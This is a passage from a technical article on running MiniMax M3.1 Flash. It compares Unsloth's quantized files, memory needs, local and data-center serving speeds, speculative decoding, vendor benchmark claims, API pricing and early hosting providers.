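| UD-IQ1_M | 1-bit | 129.4 GB | 2.4 | 134 GB |
| UD-IQ2_XXS | 2-bit | 134.9 GB | 2.5 | 150 GB |
| UD-Q2_K_XL | 2-bit | 143.9 GB | 2.7 | 160 GB |
| UD-IQ3_XXS | 3-bit | 160.0 GB | 3.0 | 176 GB |
| UD-IQ3_S | 3-bit | 175.5 GB | 3.3 | 192 GB |
| UD-Q3_K_XL | 3-bit | 194.0 GB | 3.6 | 208 GB |
| UD-Q4_K_XL | 4-bit | 249.4 GB | 4.7 | 256 GB |
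| UD-Q8_K_XL | 8-bit | 259.1 GB | 4.8 | 272 GB |

The last column gives RAM and VRAM combined. Unsloth gives 150 GB for "2-bit" in one place and 160 GB for UD-Q2_K_XL in another. The lower figure fits the smaller of the two 2-bit files, so the table lists it for that file.

These estimates are for one user and a context of 16,000 tokens. All except the 1-bit estimate leave 20 to 32 GB for the cache, the program and the operating system. The 1-bit estimate is 134 GB, but the weights alone take up 120.5 GB in the binary units that memory makers use, so leaving even 20 GB would bring the total to about 141 GB.

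Longer contexts need more memory. llama.cpp normally stores the KV cache as 16-bit numbers, so for this model the cache takes about 2 GB for 16,000 tokens and about 12 GB for 100,000. Anyone planning to use the model on a large code base should add the difference to the figures in the table.

### Why the labels don't match the sizes

The "1-bit" file averages 2.4 bits per parameter, partly because even its smallest number type uses more than one bit. llama.cpp's IQ1_M type stores weights in groups of eight. Each group is stored as an 11-bit index into a table of 2,048 patterns, in which every weight is −1, 0 or 1 before scaling. That comes to about 1.4 bits per weight, and the scale factors and a small correction raise it to 1.75.

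The rest of the difference comes from the parts of the model that get more bits. "UD" stands for Unsloth Dynamic, a method that varies the precision across the model. *MiniMax M3 ConfigI MLX*, the page for a compressed copy of M3, reports that giving every part the same few bits produced broken output. Every token passes through the attention layers, and a rounding error in a router can send a token to the wrong experts. Rounding does much less harm to the experts, which make up about 97% of the parameters, so keeping everything else at higher precision adds little to the model's size. The compressed copy keeps the routers at 16 bits and the first two and last two layers at 8 bits, yet its quantized weights average only 3.1 bits.

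At the other end of the table, the "4-bit" and "8-bit" files differ by less than 10 GB, although an 8-bit file is normally almost twice as large as a 4-bit one. At 8 bits each, 428 billion parameters would take up 428 GB. The two files are close in size because MiniMax published the experts of M3.1 Flash in 4 bits, and storing them in 8 would double their size without recovering the detail already lost to rounding.

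Unsloth therefore left the experts in their original NVFP4 format and converted the remaining parts from 8 bits to 16. The file size matches this to within 1 GB, since the routed experts take up 232.4 GB and the other parameters, about 13 billion at 16 bits, take up 26 GB. So the "8-bit" file contains hardly any 8-bit numbers. It is also 9 GB larger than the official checkpoint but holds the same information, because a 16-bit number can represent each of MiniMax's 8-bit values exactly.

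The 4-bit file probably has the same experts as the larger file and saves 10 GB by compressing the other parts. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, a guide to another large model, lists equivalent files that are similarly close in size, at 500.7 and 508.4 GB.

### What Unsloth measured

Unsloth used two measures to compare its quantized versions' predictions with the original model's on seven kinds of text: coding, math, chat, tool use, multilingual text, reasoning and agent work.

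Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Top-1 agreement, the simpler measure, is the share of positions at which the copy and the original give the same token the highest probability. Across the seven categories, the 1-bit file reached about 89.9%, UD-Q2_K_XL 91.5% and the 4-bit file 98.0%.

KL divergence compares the probabilities of all tokens, not just the most likely one. At each position, it is the sum over all tokens of p × ln(p/q), where p is the original model's probability for a token and q is the quantized copy's. It is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

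Top-token agreement and KL divergence can rank the same changes differently. Suppose the original gives "big" 51% and "large" 49%, and the copy gives them 49% and 51%. The top token has changed, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008, and no reader would notice. Now suppose the original gives the right file name 90% and a wrong one 10%, while the copy gives them 60% and 40%. This counts as agreement because the top token is the same, but the KL divergence is 0.23. The second change is far more dangerous. At MiniMax's recommended temperature of 1.0, the model draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the copy would pick the wrong file name four times as often as the original.

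KL divergence is therefore the better guide for this model, but Unsloth presents it only as a chart with a logarithmic axis. Its guide gives exact top-1 figures for two of the categories:

| File | General chat | Math |
|---|---|---|
| UD-IQ1_M (1-bit) | 86.2% | 94.9% |
| UD-Q2_K_XL (2-bit) | 88.5% | 95.7% |
| UD-Q3_K_XL (3-bit) | 92.6% | 97.4% |
| UD-Q4_K_XL (4-bit) | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| UD-Q8_K_XL (8-bit) | 97.8% | 99.3% |

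Agreement is higher in math than in chat, probably because a line of algebra often has only one sensible next token.

Unsloth calls the file in the last row a lossless conversion, yet it disagrees with the original on 2.2% of chat tokens, probably because different software does the arithmetic differently. MiniMax's design also rounds the numbers that pass through the experts to 4 bits, so a program that keeps them more precise will get slightly different probabilities from identical weights. When two tokens are almost tied, this small difference can change which one ranks first. The highest score a copy could get on chat in this test is therefore about 97.8%, and the 4-bit file is half a percentage point below that.

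The largest improvement is between the 3-bit and 4-bit files, where multilingual agreement rises from 90.8% to 97.6%, presumably because the 4-bit file is the first that keeps the experts as MiniMax trained them. The 8-bit file adds very little. Among the smaller files, UD-Q2_K_XL is a reasonable choice for someone with 160 GB, but its agreement on coding is 91.2%, compared with 97.6% for the 4-bit file, so it picks a different token in about one position in 11 instead of one in 42.

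Unsloth also compared its files with ordinary llama.cpp copies. Both kinds use an importance matrix, a record of which weights matter most when the model processes sample text. UD-Q3_K_XL had higher agreement in all seven categories than an ordinary copy of about 230 GB, despite being 36 GB smaller. Unsloth has an interest in promoting its own method, but using seven categories makes it harder to win by tuning the copies to one kind of text, and anyone with enough memory could repeat the comparison.

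### Agreement on tokens and success at tasks

These percentages measure how often each copy chooses the same token as the original, not how often it completes a task. If an agent wrote 20,000 tokens to fix a bug, the 2-bit copy, at 91.5% agreement, would differ from the original in about 1,700 places, and the 4-bit copy, at 98.0%, in about 400. If every difference ruined the task, even the lossless file would never finish one, so most differences must be harmless, such as a synonym or a different variable name.

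The result depends on how many are harmful, which the test doesn't measure. Take only tasks that the original model would complete:

| Share of differences that ruin the task | 2-bit copy succeeds | 4-bit copy succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 84% | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 67% |

The agreement figures are consistent with both rows, so users can't tell from them whether the 2-bit copy is slightly worse or nearly useless on long tasks.

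Two other things complicate the estimate. Tests of this kind usually run on fixed text, so the copy starts from the same correct context at every position. In real work it has to continue from its own earlier mistakes, which can lead to more. But an agent that runs its code and sees an error message can often correct itself, so the mistake only delays the task instead of ruining it.

A better test would give each copy whole tasks and count how many it completes. *EXL3 quants of MiniMax-M2* does this on a small scale for an older MiniMax model. EXL3 is the format of ExLlamaV3, a program for running models on consumer graphics cards. The page lists eight copies of M2 with their KL divergence and their scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Four of the copies, and the original, are enough to show the pattern:

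| Bits per weight | KL divergence | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.400 | 80.5% |
| 2.04 (optimized) | 0.297 | 87.1% |
| 3.04 (optimized) | 0.117 | 87.2% |
| 4.03 (optimized) | 0.077 | 87.8% |
| Original | – | 87.2% (unconfirmed) |

As the bit count falls from 4.03 to 2.04, KL divergence almost quadruples, but the score hardly changes. One problem is worth 0.6 points, so differences of a point or two are probably due to chance. Only the plain 2.00-bit copy is clearly worse, by about 11 problems. The optimized 2.04-bit copy is just 2% larger and avoids this drop, which suggests that the allocation of bits can matter more than the total number.

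M2's HumanEval results are encouraging for people who want short pieces of code from a 2-bit copy, but they are much weaker evidence of how well a copy would work as an agent. A HumanEval answer is a single function, often a dozen lines long, so the model has few chances to go wrong and never has to keep track of earlier steps. The results also may not carry over to M3.1 Flash, a different model whose experts were stored in only 4 bits to begin with. Anyone choosing between two of the M3.1 Flash files should try both on a few dozen of their own tasks.

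### Which machines can hold which file

| Machine | Total memory | Largest file that fits Unsloth's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| MacBook or NVIDIA DGX Spark | 128 GB | None |
| PC with 128 GB and a 24 GB graphics card | 152 GB | UD-IQ2_XXS |
| PC with 192 GB and a 24 GB graphics card | 216 GB | UD-Q3_K_XL |
| Mac Studio | 256 GB | UD-Q4_K_XL, with nothing to spare |
| Workstation with 256 GB and 72 GB of graphics memory | 328 GB | UD-Q8_K_XL |
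| Four DGX Sparks | 512 GB | UD-Q8_K_XL |

Machines with 128 GB of memory are almost large enough. The 1-bit weights would leave about 7 GB for everything else, so a determined owner might start the model with a very short context. Unsloth recommends such machines for its smallest copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much larger model, but 110.6 GB of that copy is a lookup table that can stay on an SSD because each token needs only a few of its rows. Keeping M3.1 Flash's experts on an SSD would not work well because the model needs too much data from them.

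A 256 GB Mac Studio has exactly as much memory as the 4-bit file is estimated to need. UD-Q3_K_XL would be safer because it would leave 48 GB free for longer contexts and other programs.

Two DGX Sparks also have 256 GB between them, but they are a poor substitute for one larger machine because each runs its own operating system and the model has to fit in the memory left over. olka-fi's *MiniMax M3 MXFP4* warns that a 4-bit copy of M3 won't fit on two 128 GB machines, even though that copy's weights are about 11 GB smaller than those in the 4-bit file for M3.1 Flash.

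### The cost of splitting the model

In Macs and DGX Sparks, the processor and the graphics chip share one pool of memory. In an ordinary PC, the graphics card has its own memory, which is fast but small, so most of M3.1 Flash has to stay in the slower main memory.

In the 4-bit file, the experts used for one token take up about 7.3 GB. PCIe 4.0 with 16 lanes, a common connection between main memory and a graphics card, carries at most 32 GB per second. A PC that copied the experts to the card for every token would therefore generate at most about four tokens per second.

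It is usually better to keep the experts in main memory and run them on the main processor, while the graphics card holds the parts that every token uses. In the 4-bit file, those parts take up about 17 GB, so they fit on a 24 GB card. Speed then depends mainly on how fast the processor can read main memory. A typical desktop PC with two memory channels reads about 90 GB per second, which allows up to 12 tokens per second. A workstation with eight channels reads about 300 GB per second and could reach 40 tokens per second. A 2-bit file roughly doubles these limits because its experts are about half as large.

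Real speeds are lower. In *getting 20 t/s with UD-Q4_K_XL and 72 VRAM*, SlavikF reports running an older, smaller MiniMax model at 20 tokens per second, and more slowly with longer contexts, on a workstation with eight memory channels and two graphics cards. M3.1 Flash would probably be slower on the same machine because it has more active parameters.

At 20 tokens per second, an ordinary answer appears faster than most people read. But M3.1 Flash can write out its reasoning before it answers, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than eight minutes. The model has five effort settings, from "low" to "max". Unsloth uses "high", but a home user may want a lower setting for simple questions.

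Reading the prompt can take even longer. SlavikF's machine read 67 tokens per second, so a prompt of about 2,000 tokens took half a minute. At that rate, a programming agent that loads 100,000 tokens of code would need 25 minutes before it wrote anything. Reading is slow because a long prompt uses nearly all the experts, not just a few. Once the context is cached, the program only has to read new tokens, so the long wait comes mostly at the start of a session.

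Machines with shared memory avoid the slow connection to a graphics card, but a group of them has to exchange data over a network. *MiniMax-M3-AWQ on 4× GB10, fp8 KV, 262k context, adaptive reasoning, ~30 tok/s* is a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum about running M3 on four machines with the chip used in the DGX Spark. One person who tried the setup on a few web design tasks got about 25 tokens per second. The owner of an eight-machine group discussed a rule of thumb that more machines don't make the model faster for a single user, because they have to wait for each other after every layer. The owner hoped a faster network would help but had no measurements yet.

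The person with the web design tasks said M3 seemed "kind of lazy" and often made assumptions instead of gathering the context it needed. This user preferred GLM-5.2 for anything that didn't require a very long context. One report is not enough to tell whether the compression caused this or whether M3 does the same at full precision.

### Software and missing features

The GGUF files need a version of llama.cpp that supports M3.1 Flash. When Unsloth wrote its guide, that support was still a proposed change (number 31192), so users had to download and compile the code or use a suitable build of Unsloth's desktop app. Unsloth's Hugging Face page also gives a command that installs the standard version of llama.cpp, which works only if that version already includes the change. The command selects the 4-bit file by default, so someone with a smaller machine would need to change the file name to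 avoid a 249 GB download.

Image input requires a separate file of about 1.7 GB, which converts pictures into a form the model can process. Unsloth's app turns on images and the DSpark draft model automatically. Both use extra memory, so it may be better to run without them on a machine that barely holds the weights.

Mac owners can also use MLX, Apple's software for running models on its chips. *MiniMax M3 MLX 4bit*, by pipenetwork, gives commands for loading a 4-bit copy of M3 on a Mac and connecting it to Pi, a coding agent. The 3.1-bit copy in *MiniMax M3 ConfigI MLX* needs about 200 GB, so it fits on a Mac with 256 GB of memory.

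Before downloading an MLX copy of M3.1 Flash, a Mac owner should check that the software supports sparse attention, which can need chip-specific code, as olka-fi notes about running M3 on a DGX Spark. Without sparse attention, the program would have to read the whole context for every token. At 100,000 tokens with a 16-bit cache, it would read about 12 GB of keys and values per token, roughly the size of the active weights. With sparse attention, it would read about 2 GB. The difference would hardly matter in a short chat, but the extra reading would make long programming sessions much slower.

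## Measured speed and cost of serving the model

A data-center server can generate hundreds of tokens per second for one user of M3.1 Flash, or process tens of thousands per second on each GPU for many users, but it can't do both at once. vLLM's highest speed for one user on NVIDIA's GB300 is 418.9 tokens per second. On coding-agent work, a four-GPU server rented for $20 an hour would have to process about 976 million tokens an hour to match MiniMax's API price, so the API is cheaper for most small teams.

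### Three measures of speed

Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the answer's first token. Output speed is how many tokens per second one user receives after that. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives these definitions from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. SemiAnalysis calls the speed for one user "interactivity".

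The company that runs the server also cares about throughput, the number of tokens per second that each GPU handles across all users. Some testers count only the tokens the model generates, while others also count the tokens in the prompts.

The cloud company Lambda tested M3 on a server with eight NVIDIA Blackwell B200 GPUs, sending 32 requests at a time. Each request had 8,192 tokens of input and 2,048 of output. Users waited 1.44 seconds on average for the first token and then got another every 19 milliseconds, so a full answer took about 40 seconds, or 50.6 tokens per second. Across 32 users, the server generated about 1,620 tokens per second. The prompts were four times as long as the answers, so the total including input was 8,098 tokens per second. Throughput per GPU was therefore 202 tokens per second counting only output, or 1,012 counting both input and output.

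### Why speed per user and throughput trade off

A GPU has to read the model's weights from memory each time it generates a token, but it can use one read for many users. Suppose four B300s, each reading 8 terabytes per second, serve a single user. They read about 18 GB of weights per token, which takes 0.57 milliseconds and limits the user to about 1,760 tokens per second. With 64 users, they read about 87% of the experts at each step, or 213 GB of weights in total, which takes 6.7 milliseconds. Each user then gets at most 150 tokens per second, for a combined 9,600. Real speeds are lower because the chips also have to read the KV cache, do the calculations and exchange data.

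SemiAnalysis measured the trade-off for M3 on B200s, with a coding-agent workload:

| Speed per user (tokens/s) | Total tokens/s per GPU | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 51,832 | $0.009 |
| 100 | 47,274 | $0.010 |
| 150 | 42,249 | $0.011 |
| 200 | 36,188 | $0.013 |

Making the model 2.7 times as fast for each user raises the cost per token by about 44%, because the GPU costs the same per hour but processes fewer tokens. According to *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (jianyuh, 2026), the expensive "fast modes" that some AI companies sell work the same way and need only fewer users per GPU, not special hardware.

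The number of simultaneous requests can affect throughput more than the chip does. In SemiAnalysis's *Running MiniMax M3 on B300*, each GPU processes 11,209 tokens per second while each user receives 50 tokens per second, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. Lambda's users got the same speed, but each of its GPUs handled an eleventh as many tokens. Lambda had four requests per GPU, while SemiAnalysis's figure implies about 25. Newer software and a smaller number format probably account for much of the remaining difference.

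### Why totals with cached input look so large

The largest throughput figures come from AgentX, the coding-agent benchmark that SemiAnalysis launched in August. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*, AgentX replays sessions that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, agreed to share. The public recordings include each request's length, its timing and how much of it repeats earlier text, but not the text itself.

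A coding agent sends its whole history with every request, so the server has already processed nearly all of the input. More than 95% of the input in AgentX comes from the cache (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, *AgentX*, 2026). The server doesn't have to recompute this text, but the total still includes it.

Suppose an agent with a history of 100,000 tokens runs a test that returns 2,000 tokens of error messages, and the model writes 500 tokens in reply. This step adds 102,500 tokens to the total, although the server computes only 2,500 of them. At this ratio, a GPU that processes 100,000 tokens per second generates only about 490 per second.

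Cached tokens still require some work, because the server has to store their keys and values and M3.1 Flash's indexer has to scan them. A total that includes them is fair for comparing two chips on the same agent workload, but it isn't comparable with a count of generated tokens. For example, vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that M3 generates 342.4 tokens per second per GPU on AMD's MI355X with 32 sessions, while SemiAnalysis reports 42,766 total tokens per second for the same model and chip on AgentX. Most of that 125-fold difference probably comes from what each test counts.

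### How speculative decoding works

An example from vLLM (2026) shows how a draft model lets the large model produce several tokens per pass. The text so far is "The weather today is":

1. The small draft model proposes "sunny and warm outside".
2. The large model checks all four words in one pass. It can do this because it already has a guess for every position and doesn't need to write one word before considering the next.
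3. It accepts "sunny" and "and", but replaces "warm" with "clear". It discards "outside", which followed the wrong word.
4. The draft model makes new guesses from "The weather today is sunny and clear".

The large model has produced three tokens in one pass instead of three. If it accepts every guess, it also adds a token of its own.

When a model samples tokens at random according to their probabilities, the standard method preserves the large model's probabilities exactly, so a poor draft model makes the system slower but not less accurate. Suppose the draft model gives "warm" 60% and "clear" 40%, while the large model gives them 30% and 70%. The large model always accepts "clear" but accepts "warm" only half the time, and otherwise replaces it with "clear". "Warm" then appears 30% of the time and "clear" 70%, just as they would without the draft model.

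If each guess has the same chance *a* of being right and the draft model proposes *k* tokens, the large model produces an average of 1 + *a* + *a*<sup>2</sup> + … + *a*<sup>k</sup> tokens per pass. With vLLM's settings for AMD (three guesses) and NVIDIA (seven), that gives:

| Chance that each guess is right | Tokens per pass, 3 guesses | Tokens per pass, 7 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
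| 80% | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 90% | 3.4 | 5.7 |

Extra guesses help much more when the draft model is good. They also add work, particularly in a mixture of experts. With one user, a normal pass reads 4 routed experts per layer. A pass that checks seven guesses covers eight positions and would read about 29 if the router chose at random. Neighboring tokens often share experts, so the real number is probably lower. A busy server reads most experts anyway, but checking wrong guesses uses computing power that could have served other users.

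### DSpark and DFlash 2

Users of M3.1 Flash can choose between the DSpark draft model that MiniMax supplies and DFlash 2 draft models that other developers train. Both types use the large model's internal state, so a draft model has to match the large model it runs with.

DFlash proposes a whole block of tokens at once, which is fast, but the guesses may not fit together. If a function could continue with "return None" or "raise ValueError", a model that guesses both words at the same time might propose "raise None". DSpark adds a small correction step that adjusts each guess to fit the ones before it. It also estimates how reliable its guesses are and can submit only the first part of the block, so the large model does less work on guesses it would probably reject.

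DSpark's design is more careful, but a well-trained DFlash 2 model could be faster on the kind of text it was trained for. In vLLM's tests on AMD chips, the benefit varied with the method, the number of guesses, the model and the workload. Someone choosing between the two should measure how many guesses the large model accepts on their own prompts.

The best measured example of DSpark's effect is on another model, Kimi K3. LMSYS (2026), the group behind SGLang, trained a DSpark draft model for it and raised single-request speed from about 113 to 423 tokens per second, a factor of 3.7. M3.1 Flash may gain more or less, because it is much smaller and uses a different draft model.

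### What vendors report for M3.1 Flash

vLLM published these peaks for agent workloads on the day of the release:

| Hardware | Highest speed for one user | Highest throughput or value |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GB300 | 418.9 tokens/s | – |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 724.9 tokens/s | 191,500 total tokens/s per GPU |
| AMD MI355X | – | 133.3 million total tokens per dollar |

The dollar figure is based on the total cost of owning the chip rather than a rental price. vLLM's summary doesn't give the number of simultaneous sessions for each peak, but the two Rubin figures almost certainly come from different settings, because a server reaches its highest speed per user with very few sessions and its highest throughput with many.

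SGLang's developers report over 1,000 tokens per second for a single request and about 100,000 per GPU on an agent workload. The single-request figure is plausible, since four B300s could read the weights fast enough for about 1,760 tokens per second even without speculative decoding. NVIDIA reports up to 200,000 tokens per second per GPU on its Vera Rubin system, which combines Rubin GPUs with Vera processors. This is within 5% of vLLM's figure for Rubin.

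In its launch post, MiniMax reports a median speed of more than 170 tokens per second for API users, and over 200 at times. It credits "more aggressive sparsity" for the efficiency gain, but neither MiniMax nor 凤凰网科技 measures how much each change to the model contributes.

vLLM's own tests show how little a faster component can change the whole. New code for the draft model's attention is 1.3 to 2 times as fast as the old code, but it shortens a full pass by only 5%. Another change reduces the time for the expert calculations by 20% when the server reads prompts, and the server then reads prompts 7% faster. Combining several steps before attention does more for users, because it lowers the median time to first token by about 19% on four GPUs. The indexer runs up to 3.3 times as fast when four GB300s divide a context of 512,000 tokens between them, but this matters mainly for very long sessions.

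### How the claims compare with public tests

SemiAnalysis's public InferenceX results for M3 make several of these figures plausible, but they can't confirm them because M3.1 Flash is a different model. SemiAnalysis's public page for M3.1 Flash opens on 4-bit runs with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, a test that SemiAnalysis marks as deprecated for M3. Results from that test can't confirm or refute an AgentX figure because the test has far less cached input. Readers can check a vendor's claim by comparing AgentX runs at the same speed per user.

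| Claim for M3.1 Flash | Closest public result for M3 | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM: 418.9 tokens/s per user on GB300 | Up to 438 in a comparison of B300 and MI355X | Plausible |
| vLLM: 133.3 million tokens per dollar on MI355X | About 100 million at 152 tokens/s per user | Plausible, especially at a lower speed per user |
| SGLang: about 100,000 tokens/s per GPU | 77,586, the highest for any B300 setup | Possible, but higher than the M3 result |
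| vLLM and NVIDIA: 191,500 to 200,000 per GPU on Rubin | None on Rubin | Untested |
| SGLang: over 1,000 tokens/s for one request | 438 per user | Untested; AgentX is a different workload |

M3.1 Flash should outperform M3 on the same chip because its KV cache is smaller and the server reads less data per token. The M3 results therefore give no reason to lower a vendor's figure. But a peak figure is a poor basis for planning, since the server may reach it at a speed or waiting time that users wouldn't accept. vLLM (2026) plots its AgentX results against P90 interactivity, the speed that nine in ten requests reach or exceed, which is a stricter standard than MiniMax's median.

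AgentX may also measure the effect of speculative decoding inaccurately. The recordings don't include the original text, so the test substitutes other text, which the draft model may predict better or worse than real code.

The ranking of chips can change within weeks. In one SemiAnalysis comparison, the MI355X processes 21,452 tokens per second at a speed of 149 tokens per second per user, while the GB300 processes 35,258. In SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 428B · Chip comparison*, the MI355X reaches 42,766 at nearly the same speed per user and ties with the B300. The second result is probably newer, since SemiAnalysis keeps rerunning its tests with new software. AMD's engineers had already tripled M3's output on the MI355X after the model's release without changing how they divided it among the GPUs.

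That comparison wrongly describes the MI355X as "52% cheaper per token" than the B300. The MI355X costs $0.010 per million tokens and the B300 roughly $0.015, so the B300 is about 52% more expensive and the MI355X about a third cheaper.

More expensive systems don't always help either. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* reports that ordinary B200 and B300 servers processed more M3 tokens per dollar than the GB300, which usually comes in a rack of 72 connected GPUs. The likely cause was the software that assigns requests to GPUs, which has more work when there are many long sessions. A companion article found the best M3 results on pairs of B300s running TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's inference framework, with vLLM close behind. This is encouraging for anyone considering a two-GPU server for M3.1 Flash.

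### Matching MiniMax's API price

MiniMax charges $0.15 per million input tokens, $0.015 per million cached input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, and most other providers match these prices, according to ModelIndex.ai's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

To compare this with self-hosting, assume that four B300s cost $5 each per hour to rent, or $20 in total. Actual rental prices vary with the supplier and the length of the contract. Assume also that the server only does the kind of agent work described above:

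| Part of one step | Tokens | API price |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 100,000 | $0.0015 |
| New input | 2,000 | $0.0003 |
| Output | 500 | $0.0003 |
| Total | 102,500 | $0.0021 |

At this price, $20 buys about 9,520 steps. The rented server would therefore have to process 976 million tokens per hour: 952 million cached, 19 million new and 4.8 million generated. That is about 67,800 tokens per second per GPU, sustained throughout the rental.

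M3 processed 42,346 tokens per second on a B300, at 152 tokens per second per user. A server with that throughput would cost 1.6 times as much as the API, even if it were always busy. If M3.1 Flash reached SGLang's figure of 100,000 tokens per second on the rented GPUs, the server would match the API's price when it was busy 68% of the time.

The result depends heavily on the rental price and on how much input comes from the cache. The table gives the throughput needed to match the API, for agent steps and for chat requests with 8,000 tokens of new input and 1,000 of output:

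| Cost per GPU-hour | Agent work (tokens/s per GPU) | Chat without cached input (tokens/s per GPU) |
|---|---|---|
| $2.26 | 30,600 | 3,100 |
| $3.00 | 40,700 | 4,200 |
| $5.00 | 67,800 | 6,900 |

SemiAnalysis's M3 figures imply a cost of about $2.26 per hour for a very large cloud company that owns its B300s. Such a company could run agents for less than MiniMax charges, which suggests that MiniMax's price can cover the cost of its chips, though not necessarily its research and staff.

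Self-hosting is more competitive for chat because MiniMax charges ten times as much for new input as for cached input. M3 reached 11,209 tokens per second per B300 on a similar chat workload, so a server rented at $5 per GPU-hour would need to be busy only about 62% of the time to break even. A company that processes many different documents with little repeated text may therefore save money by renting GPUs, even if a company that runs coding agents would not.

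Most small teams would struggle to keep a server busy enough to make renting it cheaper than using the API. If 20 programmers each run an agent that takes one step per minute, they make 1,200 requests per hour and pay MiniMax about $2.50. Renting four GPUs for that hour would cost $20, and renting two would cost $10. The team would need about eight steps per programmer per minute to spend $20 an hour on the API, and the server would then have to process 68,000 tokens per second per GPU. Renting compares even worse if the team has to pay for the server on nights and weekends when nobody uses it.

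vLLM's claim that self-hosting M3 and two other open models has a "14.6×–106×" cost advantage over Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is much less useful for this decision. It compares the cost of running one model with the retail price of another. For someone who has already chosen M3.1 Flash, the alternative is MiniMax's API or another provider's, at a small fraction of the price of Opus. A team that can use those services will usually need a reason other than cost to run its own server, such as keeping its code private.

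## Hosting companies and early use

Together AI, Fireworks AI and Tenstorrent all served M3.1 Flash within weeks of its release, and three other providers listed it on the first day. The largest usage figures, including more than 100 trillion tokens in 72 hours, come from before MiniMax published the weights, so they reflect demand for the hosted model, not for the downloadable weights. In tests by Artificial Analysis, M3.1 Flash scored well above M3 but far below M4, which MiniMax released in December without open weights.

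### Which providers had the model running

MiniMax named six hosting providers for the day of the release: Together AI, Fireworks AI, Nebius, Baseten, Modal and DigitalOcean. 凤凰网科技 writes that the model already ran on these platforms, while 杨 writes that MiniMax and the companies were jointly working on first-day access. Both articles end the list with 等 ("and others"), so MiniMax may have had more partners.

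Prices and outage reports are better evidence that a company hosts the model than an announcement is, because an outage report shows that the company was running it. ModelIndex.ai's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed*, which takes its prices from OpenRouter, listed MiniMax, Together AI, InferenceNet, Parasail and Wafer as sellers at 05:14 UTC on October 23, about four hours after the first news of the weights. Together AI was the only one of the six named partners on the list, but the other five may have been selling access on their own sites instead of through OpenRouter.

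Fireworks AI was running the model by November 4. *Service Degradation for MiniMax M3.1 Flash* (2026), an entry on the company's status page, records a slowdown that evening, which engineers resolved within five minutes. The slowdown affected the "serverless" service, in which customers share servers that the provider manages. The entry doesn't show whether Fireworks began offering the model on the first day or later.

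Together AI had a more serious problem a week later. According to outages.live's *Together AI* (2026), a major outage of the company's M3.1 Flash service began at 01:21 UTC on November 11 and was still going on five minutes later. Several companies sell the same model, so customers can prepare for such outages by opening an account with a second provider.

| Provider | Evidence | Price per million tokens (input / cached input / output) | Context limit | Number format |
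|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Its own API, from October 19 | $0.15 / $0.015 / $0.60 | 1.05 million | – |
| Together AI | Price listing on October 23; outage on November 11 | $0.15 / $0.015 / $0.60 | 1.05 million | – |
| Fireworks AI | Its own status page on November 4 | – | – | – |
| Tenstorrent | Its own statement about its hosted service | – | – | – |
| InferenceNet | Price listing on October 23 | $0.10 / $0.01 / $0.55 | 1 million | 4-bit |
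| Parasail | Price listing on October 23 | $0.15 / $0.015 / $0.60 | 1.05 million | 8-bit |
| Wafer | Price listing on October 23 | $0.15 / $0.015 / $0.60 | 1.05 million | – |
| Nebius, Baseten, Modal, DigitalOcean | MiniMax's announcement | – | – | – |

A dash means the evidence in the second column doesn't include the figure. The announcement doesn't make clear whether the model was live at the four companies in the last row, so a buyer should check each company's catalogue.

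Companies can also mean different things by "support". Modal, for example, mainly rents out computing power on which customers run their own programs. Its support could be just a tested script that downloads the weights and starts vLLM on rented GPUs. Customers would then pay for GPU time instead of paying per token, even when nobody was using the model.

### Comparing the offers

Three of the four outside providers on ModelIndex.ai's list charged the same as MiniMax. A provider would struggle to charge more for the same model, and customers may have reasons other than price to use one, such as an existing contract or a wish to keep data away from MiniMax.

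InferenceNet would charge about $0.0015 for the agent step in the earlier example (100,000 cached tokens, 2,000 new ones and 500 generated), 30% less than MiniMax's $0.0021. However, these were introductory prices on a very new listing. ModelIndex.ai recorded that the lowest output price rose from $0.50 to $0.55 on October 23, the day it added the model.

Switching providers in the middle of a long session can cost more than it saves. Each provider has its own cache, so the new one has to process the whole history again and charges the full input price for it. In the example, the first step at InferenceNet would cost about one cent, five times as much as another step at MiniMax, and the customer would need 15 steps there to save money overall. People who use the model through OpenRouter may want to check whether it keeps a session with one provider.

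The context limits are nearly identical. The model's full limit is 1,048,576 tokens, which the list rounds to 1.05 million, and InferenceNet's "1M" is about 5% lower. A single answer can have up to 524,288 tokens, including reasoning, so a request for the longest possible answer leaves half the context for the prompt.

MiniMax itself published M3.1 Flash with the experts in 4 bits and most of the rest in 8. With many models, "4-bit" on a provider's page means that the provider has compressed the original, but here it can describe the model as released. InferenceNet's label probably describes the official files. Parasail's 8-bit label could mean that it converted the experts to a larger format, which would take more memory without improving the model, or it could refer only to the parts that were 8-bit from the start. Neither label is a reason to expect worse answers.

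A label also doesn't show the other faults that MiniMax's Ryan Lee complained about with M2.7, such as a wrong template for formatting requests. Customers can detect these only by sending the same prompts to MiniMax and the provider and comparing the answers. Artificial Analysis compares providers this way in its Endpoint Accuracy Index. It added GLM-5.3 Flash and Muse Spark Open to the index on November 9 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

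ModelIndex.ai had no speed measurements for any of the five sellers on the first day. It tested Parasail but got no output it could time, although the same table listed Parasail's uptime as 100%. A few hours of uptime data are weak evidence of a service's reliability, so customers would benefit from a short trial before relying on any of these companies.

### Permission and credit

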